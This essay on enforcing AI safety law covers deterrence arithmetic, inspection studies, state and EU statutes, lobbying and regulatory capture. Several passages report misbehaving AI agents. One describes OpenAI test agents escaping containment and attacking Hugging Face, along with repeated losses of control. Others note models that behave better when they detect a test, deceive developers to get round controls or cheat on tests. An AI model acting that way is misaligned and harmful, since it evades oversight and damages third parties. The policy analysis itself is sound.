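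Paying evaluators for accuracy probably wouldn't work, because nobody has an agreed measure of how aligned a model is. The engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading against their own, in milligrams of dust per cubic metre. Two honest teams evaluating a model could easily disagree, and METR's own estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.3 to 3. Inspections can also mislead, since a factory can run its filters properly while the auditor is there, and a model that detects a test may behave better than in ordinary use.

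The Gujarat reform also depended on a state regulator that acted on auditors' reports and could close plants. The worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report, cut their pollution the most. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent reviews of AI but doesn't specify how to conduct them. METR can tell the public that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold, but Anthropic decides how to respond.

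## Does weak enforcement of law make AI developers less careful?

An AI company will act on an outside evaluator's finding only if ignoring it would hurt the company. Customers, staff and investors can do some of that harm. Courts and regulators can do more, but only if someone detects the violation, proves it and collects a penalty large enough for the company to notice.

### When breaking a rule pays

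Suppose the law requires AI developers to watch their agents around the clock during tests, and a developer could save $20 million a year by skipping the night shift. The penalty is $100 million. If regulators catch half of all violations, the expected penalty is $50 million, so obeying is cheaper. If they catch only one in 20, the expected penalty is $5 million, and a developer that cares only about money will skip the night shift.

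In general, if p is the chance of getting caught, F the penalty and S the saving, the developer obeys when

p × F > S

At a 5% chance of being penalized, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million before obeying became cheaper. But judges hesitate to ruin a company over a lapse, and no company can pay more than it owns. Governments are still tempted to rely on large fines because inspectors cost money.

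The limit on what a developer can pay matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a $5 billion precaution removes a 0.1% chance of an accident that would do $20 trillion of damage, and courts always make the culprit pay as much as it can. The precaution prevents $20 billion of expected damage. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so the precaution saves it only $1 billion in expected liability, and it doesn't buy it.

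Even perfect courts would fail to make AI developers careful enough if they acted only after an accident. The law has to penalise developers while they can still pay, and someone has to look for skipped precautions, because these harm no one until an accident happens.

Many companies obey laws that nobody enforces, out of conscience, out of habit, or because their engineers would otherwise resign. Weak enforcement probably does the most damage when developers compete closely, because careful ones see a careless rival save money and go unpunished.

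### Factories and a fine for late parents

The best evidence on whether inspections make companies more careful comes from workplace safety. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) told Congress about a study in which he, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of the randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years.

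The inspections had no detectable effect on jobs. Employment was an estimated 2.7% higher at the inspected firms, with a plausible range from 0.5% lower to 5.8% higher. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the range was wider, from 8.4% lower to 8.8% higher, so the study is better evidence against large job losses than against lost sales.

Levine and his co-authors counted workers' compensation claims instead of using employers' own injury logs, because an inspection often makes an employer keep better logs. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. Similarly, if a state began to enforce AI incident reporting strictly, the number of known incidents would probably rise even if developers were becoming more careful.

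*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* is weaker than a true experiment. Cal/OSHA picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which other firms had been in the draw, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. For this reason, the Department of Labor's review rates the study's causal evidence as moderate.

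The same three researchers later studied a real lottery, which the federal agency had used to choose inspection sites from 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that workplaces picked for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Inspectors never reached about a fifth of the workplaces picked, and they visited about a quarter of the others within three years, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. Inspections probably make workplaces safer, but the 9.4% estimate may be too high.

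More inspections can also achieve very little. The economists who studied Gujarat's environmental auditors ran another experiment with an Indian regulator that doubled the rate of inspection at randomly chosen plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that these plants only slightly improved their compliance. The paper's 2014 draft helps to explain why. Inspectors cited the plants for violations more than twice as often, but the regulator was no more likely to impose a costly penalty, because it largely reserved those for extreme polluters. In the formula, p rose but F stayed close to zero for most plants.

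The inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. The regulator had some idea who the worst polluters were and visited them up to ten times a year. An inspector of AI developers would likewise do better to focus on those it suspects than to visit all of them equally.

A penalty can even make behaviour worse. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that when a group of day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, and their number didn't fall when the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have begun to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teacher. A French city later fined late parents without the same result. Its charges rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude the children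 as a last resort.

### The laws that apply to AI developers

California's maximum fine for an AI developer looks more like the day-care centres' fine than the French city's. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers that also earn more than $500 million a year have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) states that developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in danger.

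Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks these rules, or doesn't follow its own plan, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every 12 minutes. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, which would have been about two hours of Anthropic's revenue. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic when it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, a thousand times the maximum fine. Even if the state caught every violation, a single fine would deter only those that saved less than $1 million, though fines for repeated violations could add up.

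The chance of getting caught is also uncertain. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although contractors may see problems that a company's employees miss.

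SB 53's supporters can answer that its main purpose is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, but makes them disclose their reasons and gives officials some power to check. It also gives legal force to plans that companies could previously ignore. The fine may matter less than the publicity, since a customer or investor who learns that a company broke its own safety plan can cost it far more than $1 million.

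Other states have followed. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, with an amendment that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois went further in July 2026. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, it was the first state to require outside audits, which large developers must commission every year from 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that these developers must publish any material change to their safety plans within 30 days and justify it. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to announce and justify dropping its promise about the fourth level of precautions.

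The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Its AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. The maximum fine rises with a company's revenue, whereas a fixed fine deters the company less as it gets richer. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that only the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and that the code of practice developers can follow to show compliance is voluntary.

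### Washington's part

No federal statute overrides the state laws, but the Trump administration has tried to weaken them by other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override some of them.

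A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Such duties are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline in November that would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so the version that protects state laws has better prospects from January.

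Uncertainty about whether state laws will survive can weaken enforcement even if nobody repeals them. A company that expects Congress or a court to cancel a state law within a year has little reason to spend heavily on complying with it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a version that the privacy group EPIC says drops many safety and testing requirements. It did so before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

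The federal government's own answer is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control:

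1. Monitoring its models during training and use, and making sure that they don't break into other people's systems.
2. An internal team to check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator to check the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive all the reports.

If every company did this well, it would be a large improvement. But the accord creates no legal duties or penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Under the accord itself, a signatory that hired a lenient auditor would risk only embarrassment.

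| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces them | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's AI safety law | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
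| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if higher |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody | None |

### California against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older and more general laws than SB 53. The case concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing experimental models, without the safeguards it puts on its public ones, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents running on those models got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Around 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

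Testing a model without safeguards isn't careless in itself, because a developer needs to know what the model can do. The dispute is about how well OpenAI contained and monitored its agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The complaint also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of withholding the details. The state blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

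California argues that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public with promises of strict control and constant oversight of its tests. It also argues that the testing is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community, such as a factory polluting a town's air. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

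If a court counted 80 violations by both OpenAI's foundation and its business, the penalties would come to only $400,000. The total could be enormous if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. Either way, court orders would probably matter more than penalties, since a judge could make OpenAI stop a kind of test until it had built a better container.

In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responds that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. It had earlier called the break-in a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on catching misbehaviour early, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California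 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). By early December no court had ruled on either claim.

OpenAI is right that others have had similar trouble. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own. This could mean containing such agents is very hard even for a careful company, but we would also expect it if no developer faced much of a penalty for failing. Four non-profit groups seem to take the second view. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business together in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four days before California acted.

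Stricter enforcement might have helped prevent the break-in, though OpenAI already had strong reasons to avoid it. According to California's complaint, swarms of its agents also attacked the company's own computers and gained control of critical systems. But a company can watch its agents more closely if it spends more money and assigns more staff. If OpenAI really missed warnings for weeks, expecting an inspector to read its logs would have given it more reason to read them first. The workplace studies suggest that such pressure reduces accidents somewhat, not that it eliminates them.

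SB 53 was already in force in July, but it's not obvious that it applied. Its reportable incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone and a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls. An attack on another company's computers doesn't clearly fit either description. Legislators also narrowed some categories in the final bill to incidents that cause harm. Officials would learn much more from a reporting rule that covered near misses, because most failures of this kind have so far hurt nobody physically.

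The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself. If companies are sued over every failure they admit, other developers may look less hard for failures or record fewer of them. Aviation regulators address this problem by waiving penalties for many pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. A similar rule for AI could reduce penalties for incidents that a developer reports within days and raise them steeply for those it hides.

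Most other public action against AI companies has also used general laws, and much of it concerns chatbots' effects on their users. In January 2026 the California Attorney General demanded that xAI stop the creation and spread of sexual images of people who had not consented (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Eight more states each sued it on 14 October, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). After the break-in, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

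So there is now some enforcement, and OpenAI's wealth has not made it immune. California sued even though AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. But these cases are slow. The agents' attack on Hugging Face took less than three days, and the state took four months to sue.

The suits may also give the White House Accord some force that its text lacks. State consumer laws punish companies for misleading the public, even about voluntary promises. If a signatory advertised an independent audit that never took place, a state could bring the same kind of claim that California has brought against OpenAI.

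### Agents that break the law for their owners

Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but someone who expects to escape punishment could deliberately order an AI agent to break the law. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders, even from the people the agents work for.

O'Keefe and colleagues start their argument from the human employees who refuse illegal orders or report them. An AI agent loyal only to its owner would do neither, and they call such an agent an "AI henchman".

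Suppose a fraud would earn its organiser $30 million, and the penalty is $100 million. It needs ten employees, each of whom has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 65%, so the expected penalty is $65 million and the fraud isn't profitable. If AI agents that wouldn't report the fraud replace eight of the employees, the chance of a report drops to 19%. The expected penalty falls to $19 million, and the fraud becomes profitable. Enforcement has weakened even though the law and the courts haven't changed, because it depended on witnesses.

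The weaker the courts, the more an owner gains from an AI agent that breaks the law unnoticed. People who rarely face punishment would pay extra for one, so some developer would have a reason to sell it to them. A developer whose agents refused to break the law would lose those customers. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to require such refusals, at least in the most dangerous uses, instead of leaving them to the market. They worry especially about governments, whose AI agents could carry out illegal orders that soldiers and officials might refuse.

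A law-following agent is designed to be less obedient to its owner. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, it gives up some direct alignment to gain some social alignment. It has to refuse illegal orders, but it doesn't have to spy on its owner or call the police.

One difficulty is deciding which laws an AI agent should follow. Countries' laws conflict, some laws are cruel, and lawyers disagree about what many of them mean. An agent that obeyed every law in a dictatorship would help the dictator. A short list of serious crimes, such as murder, fraud and breaking into computers, avoids many of these disputes, though a bad government can still define fraud to suit itself.

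The technical difficulty may be greater. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers without being told to, and an agent that believed it was in a closed test might not think it was breaking any law. If a developer cannot reliably stop its agents from cheating on a programming test, it cannot yet promise that they will obey the criminal code. A legal duty to build law-following AI would give developers a reason to solve this problem, but they would still have to find a solution.

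### When the enforcer is the danger

Better enforcement usually means a stronger state, and a strong state can abuse AI as badly as any company. A government that can shut down a laboratory can also threaten to do so unless the laboratory builds what the government wants. Even honest officials would have great influence if developers needed their permission for every new model.

The American government already has considerable power over AI without a law written for the purpose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* records that on 12 June 2026 an export-control directive blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The directive took effect without a new vote in Congress. In November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned, and Lau and colleagues report that Trump had lobbied the board directly. A president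 this involved with the companies might enforce the law more harshly against critics than against friends.

This creates a tradeoff for designers of AI law. Inspectors in the Indian study did much better when they could choose their targets, but that freedom also lets an official harass an enemy. Courts can limit the abuse by reviewing each penalty, though this causes delay. Having several enforcers also helps. OpenAI faces claims from states run by both parties, so no single official can drop them all. But if ten states each defined a dangerous model differently, a lot of time would be wasted. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, that inconsistent rules fall hardest on small companies. This is less of a concern for the frontier laws, because their heaviest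 duties apply only above $500 million in revenue.

Strong enforcement can also keep bad rules in place. A rule that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations may miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently, and companies that have spent heavily to meet an old test will resist a new one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that often opposes regulation, argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, but accepts mandatory transparency as the right place to start. A federal law that blocked new state rules could also keep outdated rules in place. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, objected to a proposed three-year block, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

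These objections are strongest against rules that tell developers exactly how to build a model and licences that an official can withdraw at will. They are much weaker against requiring companies to keep their published promises, report accidents and pay fines large enough to matter to them. Lawmakers could also give detailed rules an expiry date, so that an outdated test lapses unless someone can still justify it.

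## Can concentrated wealth bend the rules that govern AI?

AI companies can spend far more than most of their critics to influence the rules that courts and regulators enforce. This influence becomes capture when the rules or regulators come to serve the industry they should restrain. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count an outcome as capture only if the policy goes against the public interest and the industry's influence brought it about, so a company that talks legislators out of a foolish bill hasn't captured them.

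The first condition is hard to check because people disagree about what AI rules are for. In 17 interviews with Wei and colleagues, policy experts named 14 different goals, though preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews.

Capture can also take two opposite forms. In the classic account, which the economist George Stigler published in 1971, established companies want strict rules because they keep newcomers out. Later writers added a second form, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Most of the experts worried about weak or absent rules, and only three interviews touched on using rules against competitors. In early 2024, most of the experts also thought the industry had not yet captured American AI policy.

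### How money reaches the people who write the rules

Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers talk about, came up as an important kind of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in ten, and control of information in nine. Only four experts named donations, though more would surely do so today.

Washington's lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In early 2026, Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists at six large AI companies, more than one for every two members of Congress. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying between July and September 2026. According to company filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic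 y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Nvidia spent $2.15 million, OpenAI spent $1.53 million, and Anthropic spent $2.11 million, which it takes in as revenue in about 25 minutes.

Lobbying is so cheap that a company a hundredth of Anthropic's size could afford it, but an industry with a few large companies has an advantage because each has so much at stake. Suppose a rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and be worth $50 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $15 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, but each company has reason to spend hundreds of millions to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon for $50. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about small groups in 1965. It applies to any industry with a few big firms, even in a country with little inequality between households.

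AI companies' expertise is harder to match than their money. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that arguing with AI companies about technical details was like arguing with the military about its own statistics. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: fast innovation, an industry that knows much more than its regulators, and concentrated resources. In AI, concentrated resources widen the knowledge gap, because if only a handful of companies can train the best models, most of the people who know how to do it work for them.

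Officials who lack their own figures may also rely on the industry's. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, and the trade group that published the estimate also supplied its assumptions.

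Companies can offer officials jobs as well. In 2023 a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. An official who hopes for a job like that may go easy on a company long before joining it. But a government that refused to hire from AI companies, or to let its staff leave for them, would have even less expertise.

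A company can also threaten to leave. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, has warned that some services may withdraw from states whose rules are too hard to follow. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to go. A company would lose more by giving up a market of about 450 million people than it would save on compliance. The threat is more credible in a small state, or where a government depends on the company's taxes. But California sued OpenAI even though it depends on AI money more than most governments do.

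Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tactics in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 patterns and looked for them in 100 articles published around four events, including the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Of the 249 cases they found, the most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of existing law. These counts partly reflect what journalists can see, which usually includes public messaging but not private meetings. The counts also record attempts at influence, many of which may have failed.

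### Do the rich usually get their way?

The best-known evidence that American policy follows the affluent comes from Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people with median incomes and people at the 90th income percentile. They also recorded which major interest groups took a side and whether the government made the change within four years.

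Gilens and Page found that support from middle-income people predicted which policy changes the government adopted, but this relationship almost disappeared once they controlled for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

The main reply is that the rich and the middle mostly want the same things. Using the same data, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens. The model also explains only about 7% of the variation in which changes went through.

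Gilens and Page can answer that people who agree with the powerful can get the policies they want without having any power themselves. That is fair, but it makes influence very hard to measure, because most of the evidence comes from the few questions on which average and affluent Americans disagreed.

The study is of limited use for AI because someone at the 90th income percentile is more likely to be a dentist than the founder of an AI company, and dentists probably have similar views to people on average incomes about whether to test dangerous models. Two other results are more useful. Business groups had their own influence on policy, and American government was slow to change anything, which helps a company that wants no new law. Even when about four-fifths of the public favoured a new policy, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

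### Inequality and corruption

Jong-sung You and Sanjeev Khagram compared 129 countries in *A Comparative Study of Inequality and Corruption* (2005). They argued that as inequality grows, the rich have more to lose from fair rules and more money to bend them with, while the poor find it harder to hold anyone to account. People may also come to regard corruption as normal.

More unequal countries were more corrupt, but corruption can also cause inequality, for instance when a minister gives public land to friends. To separate cause from effect, You and Khagram looked for things that affect inequality but should have no other connection with corruption. One was the share of adults in the middle of their working lives. When that group is large, more people compete for well-paid senior jobs, which tends to reduce inequality. Bribery doesn't change a country's age structure, so inequality that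 follows from age structure cannot be a result of bribery. Countries with more inequality of this kind were also more corrupt. Inequality affected corruption at least as much as economic development did, and the effect was stronger in democracies, where the rich can't rely on repression and have more reason to buy influence.

The method fails if age structure affects corruption in some other way. Countries with many middle-aged people also tend to be richer and better educated, and statistical controls may not fully account for these differences. The measures of corruption relied largely on the opinions of experts and business people.

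Later work supports part of the claim. Chong and Gradstein (2007), in *Inequality and Institutions*, followed countries over time and found that inequality and weak institutions each made the other worse. You's own book (2015) compares the histories of South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines. After the Second World War, fear of communism pushed South Korea and Taiwan to break up large estates, while Philippine landowners largely blocked land reform. South Korea and Taiwan later became much less corrupt than the Philippines. Because the pressure for land reform came partly from abroad, low corruption at home is less likely to explain the reform, though many other differences between the three countries could explain the later gap in corruption. In Latin America, however, Dobson and Ramlogan-Dobson (2010) found that lower corruption went with higher inequality, perhaps because so many poor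 people there work in the informal economy.

This research is evidence that great inequality weakens law enforcement in general. It is weaker evidence about American AI companies, because it mostly concerns bribes and the abuse of office, and nearly everything the companies do to influence rules is legal.

### AI companies on both sides of an election

The largest legal route is the super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among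 its largest donors.

Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that the group's main arm raised. Anthropic barred the arm from spending this money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), but such a gift can free other donors' money for campaigning. Meta planned its own committees for state contests, with $20 million for California and $45 million for a wider project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

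AI companies and investors funded opposing sides in the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Elon Musk spent far more, over $445 million, though not only on AI policy.

The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June 2026. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, while Public First and other groups that favour regulation spent $19 million to support him. Other counts are lower. Sledge finds $21.3 million in campaign filings for the two networks together.

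Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same Act and promised much the same AI policies, so the $8 million bought almost no change in how the district's congressman will vote on AI. The money may not have decided the result either, since Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an advocate of regulation, claims the attacks helped Bores, who had been polling in single digits before they began.

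The spending may have influenced politicians elsewhere. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly trying to show other politicians that Leading the Future would punish anyone who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, and that Public First would protect them. If a legislator in Ohio quietly dropped a bill after watching that race, spending records wouldn't show it, so researchers could easily miss the main effect of the money.

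Opposing donors cancel out some of each other's influence. If Leading the Future had been the only network, Bores would have faced its attacks with much less help. But rich donors still had a large influence on which positions were heard. Both networks promote AI, and a candidate who wanted to halt its development could expect little support from either.

### The 2026 midterms

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races and Public First's won 10 of 17. These win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. A donor who supports 20 candidates, each with a 95% chance of winning, can expect 19 victories without changing any votes. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

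The industry mostly lost when it did take a risk. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, and her opponent won after nicknaming her "Data Center Darline". In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

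Democrats won almost everywhere, so the election results don't clearly show the effect of AI money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Without the AI industry's help, Graham might still have lost, perhaps by more.

Voters' opinions are clearer. Four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, according to Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. Two-thirds think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2% think too slowly. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. People readily tell pollsters they favour safety, and the pollsters didn't ask what they would give up for it. But a view this common in both parties makes it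 risky for politicians to side openly with the industry.

Opposition can also grow quickly. In June, Rogelberg cited research that ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. Lau and colleagues report that by November, more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The questions differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the Hugging Face break-in happened and the fights over data centres came to a head between June and November.

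### Did the money change the rules or only delay them?

The record of particular fights is mixed.

| Fight | Aim of the lobbying | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | A veto | The governor vetoed it, and a milder law, SB 53, followed a year later |
| Ten-year block on state AI laws (2025) | To pass it in Congress | The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |
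| Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China (2025) | Permission to sell | The administration agreed, but Nvidia later halted shipments |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | To stop or soften it | The state replaced it with a weaker version in May 2026 |
| Connecticut's SB 5 (2026) | A veto | The governor signed it |

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of delay. It would have required developers of the largest models to commission outside audits every year from January 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic gave an amended version tentative support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it was too broad and likely to stifle innovation. He may well have believed that without any lobbying. The later SB 53 left the audits out, and Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, so models built in 2026 and 2027 won't face the audits that California's legislature had approved.

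The best example of an individual's influence is the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, lobbied for months and had cultivated a close relationship with President Trump before the administration agreed. Huang's access to the president got him a decision quickly, but other people have nearly undone it. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Congress is now considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced ones.

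Trump gave the industry some of the relief from state AI laws that the Senate had refused. Five months after the 99–1 vote, he signed the executive order that set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. Broadband Breakfast reports that the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's political committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and four large technology companies pledged money for his White House ballroom. Trump may have opposed state AI rules anyway, and no published evidence shows that the gifts changed his mind.

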